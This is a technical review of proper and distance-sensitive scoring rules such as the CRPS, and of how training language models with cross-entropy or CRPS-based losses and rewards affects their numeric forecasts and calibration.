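# Training and rewarding language models with distance-sensitive scores for numeric predictions

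## How a numeric forecast is scored

A distance-sensitive score grades numeric forecasts by penalizing misplaced probability more the farther it lies from the true value. The best known is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes as the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology. Large language models are usually trained with a different score, cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the exact text that followed. If the true value is 20, probability placed on 19 is scored no better than probability placed on 900. Researchers have therefore tried adding numeric distance to their training, either in the loss or in the rewards of a later training stage.

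### Predictive distributions and truthful reports

A point forecast is a single value, such as "2 goals". A predictive distribution assigns probabilities across all possible values, so it also shows how unsure the forecaster is. It can be represented by a list of probabilities, a density (probability per unit of the quantity), a set of random draws, or a set of quantiles, where each quantile is scored with its own pinball loss. The most useful form here is the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that the value is x or less.

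A point forecast doesn't show how wide the predicted distribution is. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) explain in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* that a model trained to minimise absolute error predicts the median of the distribution, and that a narrow distribution can have the same median as a wide one.

A scoring rule takes a predictive distribution and the true value and returns one number. Most of the recent literature treats that number as a penalty, so lower is better. (The standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treats it as a reward, and its formulas carry the opposite sign.)

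Plausible formulas can go badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and must state a probability p. Let the penalty be 1 minus the probability given to whatever happens. The forecaster then expects to pay

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

which keeps falling until p reaches 1. Reporting the honest 70% costs 0.42 on average and feigning certainty costs 0.30, so this penalty teaches exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in its continuous counterpart, the linear score, "despite its intuitive appeal". Squaring the error cures it. With a penalty of (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it does not, the expected cost is

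0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21,

and the only way to make that as small as possible is to say 70%.

Properness is the general form of this feature. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty for reporting P when outcomes follow Q. The score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P is Q. A forecaster who believes Q can then do no better than report Q. This argument assumes that the forecaster wants a low penalty, not that they are honest, so it also applies to machine learning. When an optimiser lowers the average score on data drawn from Q, strict properness means that the optimum is Q. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, in 1950, and McCarthy first stated the condition clearly in 1956.

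The guarantee holds only on average, so a forecaster who misreports their belief can still score better on a single event. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, compares forecasts of 100% and 90% for a home win in a match that the home side wins. The 100% forecast scores better on that match. But if the true chance was 90%, the 90% forecast was the better one, and a proper score will favor it over a long run of such matches.

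### Four scores and one football match

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the true value:

LogS = −ln p(y).

The Brier score, for a quantity with separate categories, adds up squared errors over all of them:

Brier = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where oᵢ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the rest. The ranked probability score (RPS) has the same shape but uses running totals. With Fₖ for the probability that the forecast gives to category k or anything below it, and Oₖ for the matching total of the outcome (0 below the true category, 1 from there on),

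RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)².

All three scores are proper, but they differ in which parts of the forecast they take into account. In an example simplified from Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a football match ends with 2 goals. Forecasts A, B and C all gave 2 goals a probability of 0.4 but distributed the remaining 0.6 differently.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score | RPS over 0 to 8 goals |
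|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.3 on 1, 0.4 on 2, 0.3 on 3 | 0.916 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| B: 0.4 on 2, 0.6 on 8 | 0.916 | 0.72 | 2.16 |
| C: 0.4 on 2, 0.6 on 3 | 0.916 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The logarithmic score is local: only the 0.4 on the true value enters, so all three forecasts get −ln 0.4 = 0.916. (It is also the only score that is both local and proper, apart from rescaling.)

The Brier score is non-local, but it does not depend on how far the misplaced probability is from the true value. It gives A a lower (better) score than B only because A splits its misplaced 0.6 into two halves, and the squares of the halves add up to less than the square of the whole. Forecast C moves B's 0.6 from 8 goals to 3, right next to the true value of 2, and the Brier score stays at 0.72.

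The RPS is distance-sensitive because each further step between the misplaced probability and the true value adds another term to the sum. For A, the running totals at 1 and 2 goals are 0.3 and 0.7, while the outcome's are 0 and 1, so the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. For B, the running total stays at 0.4 from 2 goals through 7, while the outcome's is already 1. Those six gaps of 0.6 give a score of 6 × 0.36 = 2.16. C has only one such gap, so its score is 0.36.

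*The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the manual of the forecasting software library scoringrules, notes that people often call any non-local score distance-sensitive. Wheatcroft keeps the two properties separate, which is useful because the Brier score, as the table shows, is non-local but not distance-sensitive.

The CRPS carries the RPS over to a quantity that can take any value on a line. The sum over categories becomes an integral over thresholds x:

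CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the true value and 1 from there upward. At each threshold the integrand is the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast: will the value be x or less? So the algebra of the rain example applies again. If outcomes follow a distribution G, the expected squared error at threshold x is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)), and the forecaster controls only the first part. It vanishes at every threshold only if F and G are the same distribution, which makes the CRPS strictly proper (for distributions with a finite mean). The integral of (F − G)² is thus the price of reporting F when G is true. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, list it beside the corresponding price under the logarithmic score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of the true density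 to the forecast density.

An equivalent formula needs no integral. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between a draw and the truth. Alone it would be improper, because a forecaster would do best by reporting a single spike at the median. The second term is subtracted as a credit for spread, just large enough to make the true distribution the best report. For forecast A the two terms are 0.60 and 0.42, which leaves 0.18; for B they are 3.60 and 1.44, which leaves 2.16. These equal the RPS values because the two scores coincide on whole numbers. The formula can also be computed from random draws alone, so it suits systems that can produce samples but not a density. Replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors gives the energy score, which scores forecasts of several quantities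 at once.

The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. If the forecast is a single number m, F jumps from 0 to 1 at m, so it differs from the outcome's step only between m and y. The gap there is 1, so the integral is |m − y|. The version with draws gives the same result, because X and X′ both equal m and the credit for spread is zero. A point forecast of 3 goals scores 1 goal, compared with 0.18 goals for forecast A. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS therefore allows a direct comparison between a forecaster who gives distributions and one who gives single numbers. The logarithmic score doesn't allow this, because a point forecast that misses assigns no probability to the outcome and receives an infinite penalty.

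### Calibration and sharpness

A low average score reflects both calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the intervals a forecaster labels 90% should contain the true value, and the share that do is called the coverage. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

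Their simulated forecasters show why calibration by itself is a weak test. Each day the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and reports that second distribution. The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Both forecasters' 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. The table adds an overconfident forecaster, who knows μ but reports a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the true 1, and gives each forecaster's long-run average scores.

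| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Coverage | Average CRPS | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 90% | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.77 |
| Overconfident | 1.64 | 59% | 0.61 | 2.23 |

Both scores rank the ideal forecaster first, as properness requires. The CRPS ranks the overconfident forecaster second because its distributions are in the right place, while the logarithmic score ranks the climatological forecaster second because the score very heavily penalizes forecasts that nearly ruled out the actual outcome. Every real forecaster is imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

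### How a language model writes a number

A language model writes text as a string of tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A number token stands for a digit or a group of digits. In an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with multi-digit tokens splits 2718281.828459045 into seven tokens (271, 828, 1, the decimal point, 828, 459 and 045), while a single-digit tokenizer needs seventeen. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses single digits, according to *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026). *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts for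 two Claude models that are consistent with groups of three digits from the left, although counts alone do not determine the exact boundaries.

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token and appends it, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a complete number is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the model gives 0.5 to "2" as the first digit, 0.8 to "0" after "2", and 1 to the number ending there, it gives 20 a probability of 0.4. The model therefore has a predictive distribution over every number it could write. Asking the same question many times and collecting the answers produces a sampled distribution. A user can also ask the model to write out probabilities, quantiles or an interval. This stated distribution need not match the sampled one.

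Most of a model's training uses cross-entropy. The model processes existing text, and at each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant method across the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The losses over the tokens of a number add up to the logarithmic score of the number. In the example, 0.693 for the "2" and 0.223 for the "0" make 0.916, or −ln 0.4. (Alternative spellings such as "20.0" complicate this slightly.) Cross-entropy is therefore a local score, and *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) objects that it penalises confusing 3 with 4 in the same way as confusing 3 with 7. This is true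 of each single training example, but the trained model can still learn distance from the data as a whole. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so its optimum is the true distribution. If values near the usual answer are more common in the data than remote ones, a well-fitted model will give them more probability.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes complete answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model gives each one a reward. The optimiser then makes the tokens of better-rewarded rollouts more likely and those of worse-rewarded ones less likely. The reward can be any number that a program can compute from a finished answer, so including numeric distance takes only a few lines of code. The reward might be minus the absolute error of the one number in the rollout (a pointwise reward), or minus the CRPS of a distribution written by the model. The pointwise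 reward is highest on average when the model answers with the median, and it gives no credit for describing the spread.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy and the CRPS would lead to the same predictive distribution, because both are strictly proper. Language models have limited flexibility and see few examples of most quantities, so their distributions are always somewhat wrong, and the choice of score affects which errors remain. The question is whether training or rewarding a language model with a distance-sensitive score gives better numeric forecasts than cross-entropy alone and, if so, for which quantities and at which stage of training.

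## When cross-entropy gives bad numeric uncertainty

A model's predictive distributions may be bad because cross-entropy doesn't account for how far a prediction is from the true value. The cause may also be the tokens that make up the number, how people recorded the training values, tuning after pretraining, or the sampling settings. A distance-sensitive loss would leave most of these other faults in place, so it helps to find the cause first.

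### Token losses add up to the score of the whole number

The token losses of a number sum to its logarithmic score because of the chain rule of probability. For a number with the digits z₁, z₂, …, z_d,

−ln P(number) = −ln P(z₁) − ln P(z₂ | z₁) − … − ln P(z_d | z₁…z_{d−1}).

Each term on the right is the cross-entropy loss of one token. *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) used the same rule in an earlier model, a recurrent network that composed numerals digit by digit.

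*LLM Processes* (2024) points out that P(1) × P(2 | 1) is the probability of everything that begins with 12, including 120 and 1,200, and not of 12 alone. To give the probability of 12 itself, either the product must include the probability of stopping, or all numbers must have the same width. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a fixed width in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*. Their models write four digits with leading zeros, and the software ignores every token except the ten digits, so the probabilities of the 10,000 possible values add up to exactly 1.

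On such a grid the logarithmic score is strictly proper, so its optimum is still the true distribution.

Cross-entropy can teach a model how often each numeric answer occurs, even though it gives no credit for near misses. Suppose the same question comes up many times, and the answer is 3 in half the cases, 4 in 30% and 7 in 20%. Each example raises the logit of the digit that occurred and lowers the logits of all the others, regardless of how close they are to it. Averaged over the examples, the change in a digit's logit is proportional to the gap between the digit's frequency and the model's probability for it, so the changes average to zero only when the model gives 50% to 3, 30% to 4 and 20% to 7. The model can learn to give 4 more probability than 7 simply because 4 occurs more often, without learning that 4 is next to 3.

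Real forecasting questions seldom repeat, though, so most have only one recorded outcome. The model must learn from other questions how to spread probability around that outcome. If cross-entropy's locality does harm, it probably does so on these questions.

### Can a model learn closeness from cross-entropy?

Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, tested the complaint about cross-entropy on models built only to predict numbers. They used an ordinary neural network to read the input features and attached a small Transformer that writes a number token by token. They trained this model with cross-entropy and compared it with several others, including a histogram head, which also learns by cross-entropy but gives one probability to each of a fixed set of bins.

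Their theory covers a quantity between 0 and 1 written with k binary digits, which amounts to sorting it into 2ᵏ bins. With N draws from a smooth density f, the expected squared error of the estimated density, integrated over the range, is roughly

(2⁻²ᵏ / 12) ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2ᵏ / N.

The first term is the error from coarse bins, which shrinks as digits are added. The second is noise, which grows because each bin gets fewer draws. For a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1, and 16,384 draws, the formula gives about 0.003 at five digits and 0.06 at ten. About five digits also worked best in the experiment.

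Training with the CRPS instead would not remove the noise term, even though cross-entropy is local, meaning that a draw in one bin contributes nothing to its neighbour. The CRPS is strictly proper too, so a model that can fit any distribution, trained to minimise the average CRPS on the same draws, would also reproduce their observed frequencies. The smoothing has to come from the model, as it did in the experiment. With only 1,024 draws and more than nine digits, the histogram head had the error that the formula predicts, while the digit decoder's error was far lower. Song and Bahri suggest that the decoder, or the way it is optimised, favours smooth distributions.

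The same ranking appeared on real tabular data. Both versions of the digit decoder had a lower average logarithmic score than the histogram head on all eleven data sets in the main comparison (for example, 0.34 and 0.40 against 1.33 for predicting aerofoil noise). A mixture of Gaussian curves, which has distance built in, was inconsistent. It beat the decoders on wine quality, with 0.05 against 0.21 and 0.24, but scored 7.49 on a robot-arm data set where they scored 0.12 and 0.19. Since the histogram and the decoders shared a local loss, the gap between them suggests that the output representation was responsible, not the score. However, these decoders were purpose-built and had no pretraining on text.

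For general language models, the best evidence comes from Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*. They gave LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral models a list of up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn at random from some distribution, with no instructions, and used the digit probabilities to calculate the probability of every possible next number. The forecasts began close to uniform and converged on the true distribution as the list grew. As they converged, they resembled a kernel density estimate, which places a small hump of probability on each observed value and averages the humps. A version with two adjustable parameters, for the width and shape of the hump, reproduced much of the models' behaviour. An observed 42 therefore also raised the probability of 41 and 43, so the models had learned which numbers are close together even though cross-entropy ignores the distance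 between numbers.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with cross-entropy in some runs and the CRPS in others. The training data had 8,000 inputs, each with one exact outcome drawn from a known two-humped distribution. All runs used the same digit decoder and the same limit of 2,250 updates, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation CRPS. Over three random seeds, cross-entropy had the better average CRPS on test data, 0.2165 against 0.2197. Its predictions were also closer to the true distributions, with an integrated squared gap between predicted and true cumulative probabilities of 0.0034, compared with 0.0058 for CRPS training.

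That result favours cross-entropy, the local score, even when measured by the CRPS. It is not conclusive, because the CRPS training was noisy. Computing the full CRPS takes 9,999 thresholds per example, and the training used two chosen at random. Cross-entropy reached its best checkpoint after about 800 updates, and the CRPS after about 2,000.

### Neighbours on different branches

Writing a number digit by digit amounts to choosing a branch of a tree at each step. For three-digit numbers, the first digit selects a block of a hundred values, the second selects a block of ten within it, and the third selects a single value. Most adjacent numbers share a branch until the last digit, but 199 and 200 are on different branches from the first. Similarly, 0999 and 1000 differ in every position, and by nine in three of them, so a loss that adds up the distances between digits gives these adjacent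 numbers a large distance.

To spread a forecast evenly over 195 to 204, a model that writes numbers digit by digit must give the first digit equal chances of being 1 or 2. After 1 it must write 9 and then a digit from 5 to 9, and after 2 it must write 0 and then a digit from 0 to 4. It has to learn the two halves of one continuous range as separate sequences. If every value were 50 higher, the first digit would always be 2 and the forecast would split only at the second digit. How hard a distribution is to learn therefore depends partly on where it falls in the decimal system. Models with a single token for every number of up to three digits don't have these splits below 1,000. Their output is closer to that of the histogram head, with about a thousand separate options whose order the model must learn.

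Because the model generates a number token by token, one wrong token at the start can also put probability far from the true value. If the true value is 200 and the model assigns it 99% probability, the logarithmic score is 0.010 whether the remaining 1% is on 201 or 900. With 201, the mean of the forecast moves by 0.01 and the CRPS is 0.0001. With 900, the mean moves by 7 and the CRPS is 0.07.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for random draws from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Almost every draw should be below 6, but one answer was around 10³¹. Song and Bahri found the same problem in decoders that write an exponent before the digits. Drawing more samples made the average worse because it raised the chance of including an extreme outlier. They reduced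 the error by training the decoder to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit. Locality and tokenisation both contribute to these errors, and a score that accounts for distance has a clear advantage in principle.

### Spellings and rounded records

Cross-entropy scores the string rather than the value, and a value can have several spellings, such as "20" and "20.0". Many tokenizers also have different tokens for "20" with and without a leading space. If a model gives the value 20 a probability of 0.4, split into 0.25 for one spelling and 0.15 for the other, the loss on the first spelling is 1.39, while the logarithmic score of the value is 0.92. Part of the loss then measures how well the model predicts formatting. An evaluator who reads only one spelling will also underestimate the probability the model gives the value. This is a fault of tokenisation and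 data preparation, and using a fixed number format removes most of it.

Rounding does more damage. If clerks record waiting times to the nearest ten minutes, the records contain many 20s and no 19s. A model trained on them with cross-entropy will learn to write 20 and avoid 19, which correctly forecasts the next record but not the actual wait. Other records give only a bound, as when a laboratory reports that a concentration exceeds the highest it tested, or an engineer stops a program at a time limit. People commonly discard such records or replace each with a single number.

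Yan and colleagues repair this and keep the logarithmic score. For a record of 20 rounded to the nearest ten, their loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all the values that would round to it:

−ln [P(15) + P(16) + … + P(24)].

The digit tree avoids adding up thousands of values one at a time, which would be slow. The probability that a three-digit number is 199 or less is the probability that its first digit is 0 or 1. For a threshold of 684, the sum has three parts: a first digit below 6, a first digit of 6 followed by a second below 8, and 68 followed by a digit up to 4. This requires only the model's digit probabilities along the path 6, 8, 4, which take one pass to compute. An interval needs at most two paths, one for each end. Digits that the record leaves open receive no target. For instance, a record of "440 to 449" trains the model to write 44 but has no direct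 effect on the third digit.

In the controlled experiment, only about a tenth of the 8,000 training values were exact, and the others were rounded or bounded. The new loss gave an integrated squared error of 0.0070, compared with 0.0159 for cross-entropy on the exact values alone and 0.0292 for cross-entropy with stand-in numbers, which also produced visible jumps at the centres of the rounding intervals. With no exact values, the new loss gave 0.0068. Training on 8,000 exact values gave 0.0038.

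The gains on real inputs were smaller. Of 11,880 training measurements of how strongly drug candidates block a heart channel, 29.8% were bounds. Including them lowered the average logarithmic score over all test reports from 5.08 to 4.68, but slightly worsened it on exact test reports, from 6.79 to 6.86. For the running times of graphics-processor programs, where simulated time limits had cut off 45.2% of the training outcomes, the CRPS fell by 6.8%, and by 5.3% with a second model, Qwen3-4B. A local loss therefore improved a distance-sensitive score once it treated the records correctly, which points to the data as the source of the problem in this case.

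An earlier remedy builds numeric distance into the model instead of the loss. One design in *Numeracy for Language Models* uses a mixture of Gaussian curves and gives the numeral "1.2" the probability that the mixture places between 1.15 and 1.25, so neighbouring values get similar probabilities. The design cut the mean percentage error by 18% on clinical text and 54% on scientific text, compared with the next best method on each.

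### Numbers in context and later tuning

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) compared models' probabilities with those implied by a text. For example, if a text says that someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, a model completing the sentence should give "red" a probability of about 50%. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The study tested twelve models on three kinds of problem: coloured objects, short stories such as lightning striking one of two species of tree, and draws from a stated range of whole numbers.

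The tuned models did badly even though the prompts asked them for calibrated probabilities. On a measure where 0 is perfect, the best of them scored 0.30 on the colour problems and 0.48 on the stories. A crude rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option scored 0.15 and 0.17. Some models mostly chose the option that came first in the text, and others mostly chose the second.

Locality cannot explain the results on the first two kinds of problem, because red is no nearer to blue than to green, so a distance-sensitive score would have no distance to measure. The evidence points to the data and tuning. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were worse calibrated on the colour problems when one of the two numbers in the prompt was much more common in web text than the other (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71). Tuning then concentrated probability on the most likely answer. On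 the number problems, that answer had an average probability of 28% in the base models and 66% in the tuned ones, where 23% would have been right.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) isolates the effect of tuning more cleanly by comparing base and tuned versions of the same model. Ansari asked the models for a random whole number from 1 to N and, instead of sampling, computed the probability of each answer from its token probabilities. He included the probability of stopping after the number and added up the spellings with and without a leading space, but left out unusual spellings, such as "1" and "7" as separate tokens where the tokenizer has a single "17".

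All 15 usable pairs became less uniform after tuning. For numbers up to 30, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966 in Gemma 3 4B, whose tuned version almost always answered 17. The smallest rise was in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. The most frequent answer varied between models, but tuned models generally avoided multiples of ten. Typical base models gave these numbers 92% to 112% of their probability under a uniform distribution, depending on the range, compared with 0% to 12% for tuned models. Tuned models also almost never answered with 1 or N.

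The base models had learned from cross-entropy and were much closer to uniform, so the local score is not the main cause here. Ansari asked the models for random numbers and did not test whether the same biases appear in their forecasts. If they do, a sampled forecast will have gaps at round numbers.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect better calibration before tuning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that gives its favourite answer 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Giving the favourite somewhat less probability on those questions would lower the cross-entropy, and a long training run should find such a simple improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

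More than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia were consistent with this account. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, whereas tuned models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reasoning at length before answering worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models. But the test counts each answer as right or wrong, so if the truth is 42, an answer of 41 is as bad as 400. The results therefore provide little evidence about the spread of a numeric forecast.

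Sampling settings can change the distribution again. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so at T = 0.5 a split of 60% and 40% becomes 69% and 31%. The software does this at each token, which can give a different result from applying it to complete numbers. If a model gives 19 a probability of 50% and each number from 20 to 29 a probability of 5%, sharpening the probabilities of the complete numbers at T = 0.5 would raise 19 to 91%. Sharpening token by token changes nothing, because the first digit is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the second digit is certain after 1 and uniform after 2. Song and Bahri found that a temperature of about 1.0 reproduced the true distribution with the least bias. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, mattered less in Ansari's tests, where it typically moved another 3.5% of the probability at temperature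 1 and a cutoff of 0.95.

If tuning damages a model's numeric uncertainty, more tuning can undo some of the damage, even with a loss that ignores the distance between numbers. Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models, from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution. One version used plain cross-entropy on sampled answers, and the other used the full set of correct next-token probabilities. Neither loss included numeric distance. On twelve families of distribution absent from training, a distance-based error measure typically fell by a factor of two to four, and the two versions were statistically indistinguishable after equal numbers of updates. No single temperature made the original models perform as well as the fine-tuned ones.

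The training that produced this improvement also substantially lowered arithmetic reasoning scores. The prompts stated the distribution, so the experiment shows that cross-entropy can teach a model to sample from a given distribution, but not that it can teach a model to find the distribution itself, as a forecaster must.

### Checks that tell the causes apart

The first three checks below need no training. They test only the distribution of a model's sampled answers, so overconfidence in the intervals it writes out needs a separate test.

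1. For sampling settings, compute the probability of each number from its tokens at temperature 1, with all common spellings and the probability of stopping, and compare the result with the answers the deployed system gives. A large gap implicates the temperature or the truncation. Where a provider hides token probabilities, compare samples at the deployed settings with samples at temperature 1 and no truncation. With 100 samples, an answer whose true share is 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

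2. For later tuning, put the same questions to the base model. The number must come at the same point in both answers. Ansari started the tuned model's reply with "Answer:" and gave the base model two worked examples to continue. If the base model has the better spread, changing or repeating the tuning is the obvious remedy.

3. For recording habits, plot the training values and count their last digits. Peaks at multiples of 5 or 10 that reappear in the forecasts come from the records. Interval losses of the kind Yan and colleagues use can remove them. So can a coarser grid, if the user doesn't need the detail.

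4. For tokenisation, add a constant to every value in the training data, so that the common values no longer straddle a boundary such as 200, then retrain and subtract the constant from the forecasts. The quantity is the same and only its digits have changed. A clear difference in the scores therefore implicates the digits.

5. For a shortage of data, train on a quarter, a half and all of the examples. If the held-out score is still improving quickly at the end, more data may be the better purchase.

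6. For locality, train the same decoder on the same data with cross-entropy and with a distance-sensitive loss, select checkpoints by the same validation score, and compare several random seeds. An advantage for the distance-sensitive loss that shrinks as the data grow would suggest that it was making up for missing examples. If the advantage persists with plenty of data, the model probably cannot represent the true distribution, and the choice of score is deciding which errors it makes.

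## Choosing between the logarithmic score and the CRPS

When a model cannot match the true distribution, choosing a score means choosing which errors to tolerate. Statisticians argued about this choice long before language models existed. Some hold that only the probability given to the actual outcome should count, while others hold that a forecast should also get credit for probability placed close to it.

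### Why a proper local score has to be logarithmic

In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proved that any smooth, proper and local score must be the logarithmic score, apart from a constant multiplier and a term that depends only on the outcome. The theorem applies to quantities with more than two possible values.

For a quantity with separate values, the argument is short. Let sᵢ(p) be the penalty when value i occurs and the forecast gave it probability p. If the true probabilities are q₁, q₂, …, the expected penalty is Σ qᵢsᵢ(pᵢ), and properness requires this to be smallest when every pᵢ equals qᵢ. At that minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one value to another must leave the expected penalty unchanged, so for every pair of values

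qᵢ sᵢ′(qᵢ) = qⱼ sⱼ′(qⱼ).

If we hold qᵢ fixed and change qⱼ, taking the difference from the probability of a third value, the left side stays the same. The right side therefore cannot depend on qⱼ and must be a constant, −c. This gives sⱼ′(q) = −c/q, and so sⱼ(q) = −c ln q + kⱼ, where kⱼ is a constant the forecaster cannot influence.

The proof needs a third value to absorb the change, so it fails when there are only two. In the rain example, the probability of rain determines the probability of no rain, so the squared penalty is proper even though it is local.

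Bernardo also justified locality by arguing that only the probability a scientist attached to a small interval around the true value should matter (quoted in Ehm and Gneiting, 2012, *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*).

For continuous quantities, "local" can have a wider meaning. A score may use the slope and curvature of the forecast density at the true value as well as its height, and still ignore the rest of the distribution. The best-known example is the Hyvärinen score,

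S = u² + 2u′,

where u is the slope of the log density at the true value and u′ is the rate at which that slope changes. Multiplying a density by a constant leaves u as it was, so the score works even for a model that gives its density only up to an unknown factor. Ehm and Gneiting characterise all the proper scores that use up to two derivatives, for smooth densities that are positive everywhere and have thin tails. In the simplest case these scores have the form

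S = K(u) − uK′(u) − K″(u)u′

for some concave function K, plus any positive multiple of the logarithmic score. K(u) = −u² gives the Hyvärinen score, and K(u) = −ln cosh u gives one that reacts less to outliers. Waghmare and Ziegel add that no local scores exist whose highest derivative is of odd order.

This wider class is of little use for language models, because their token probabilities already add up to 1 and a distribution over written numbers has no derivatives. That leaves the logarithmic score as the only proper local score for them.

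### Bits and changes of variable

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a full case for locality. He points out that a difference in the average logarithmic score has a direct meaning. In base 2, a lead of one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcomes, on geometric average, twice as much probability as the other. The difference is also a rate of return for a gambler who spreads all his money over the possible outcomes in proportion to his probabilities, at fair odds set by a rival forecaster. Each round multiplies his money by the ratio of his probability for the actual outcome to his rival's, so a lead of one bit doubles his money per round in the long run.

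Du objects that a difference in CRPS has no such meaning unless one knows the true distribution. This seems too strong, because the CRPS is in the same unit as the quantity being forecast, so a user can at least compare a score of 0.3 goals with a point forecast's error of one goal. Forecasts also have uses other than betting. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) note in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the scores that arise from decision problems are often non-local.

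Du also argues that a change of variable leaves the differences between forecasters' logarithmic scores unchanged. For example, wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. Converting speed to power multiplies every forecaster's density at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when one logarithmic score is subtracted from another.

Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS can rank two forecasts differently when the outcome is transformed, for example by cubing wind speed. Suppose the wind speed is 10 and two forecasters predicted single numbers, 7 and 12.5. Their errors are 3 and 2.5, so the second did better. After cubing, the outcome is 1,000 and the forecasts are 343 and 1,953, so the errors are 657 and 953 and the first did better. Du shows the same reversal for two full distributions when the wind speed falls between about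 11.5 and 11.9.

Whether this is a fault depends on the user. An electricity seller loses money in proportion to errors in forecast power, so it should score forecasts in units of power. A user with no particular loss in mind still has to choose a scale, such as raw values or their logarithms, and under the CRPS that choice can determine how forecasts rank.

### Credit for near misses

Du's most pointed example is about sensitivity to distance, the property that makes scores like the CRPS appealing. For a given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome equals the median, even if the forecast gave the median no probability.

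A small version of his example uses whole numbers. Forecast D gives a probability of one sixth to each of 6, 7, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Forecast E is the same forecast shifted up by three, to 9, 10, 11, 15, 16 and 17. The outcome is 10. E gives a probability of one sixth to each of 9, 10 and 11, while D gives them zero. Yet D gets the better CRPS, 1.28 compared with 1.61 for E. The spread term is the same for both, so the difference comes from the average distance to the outcome. That distance is 3 for D and 3.33 for E, whose upper group is 5 to 7 away.

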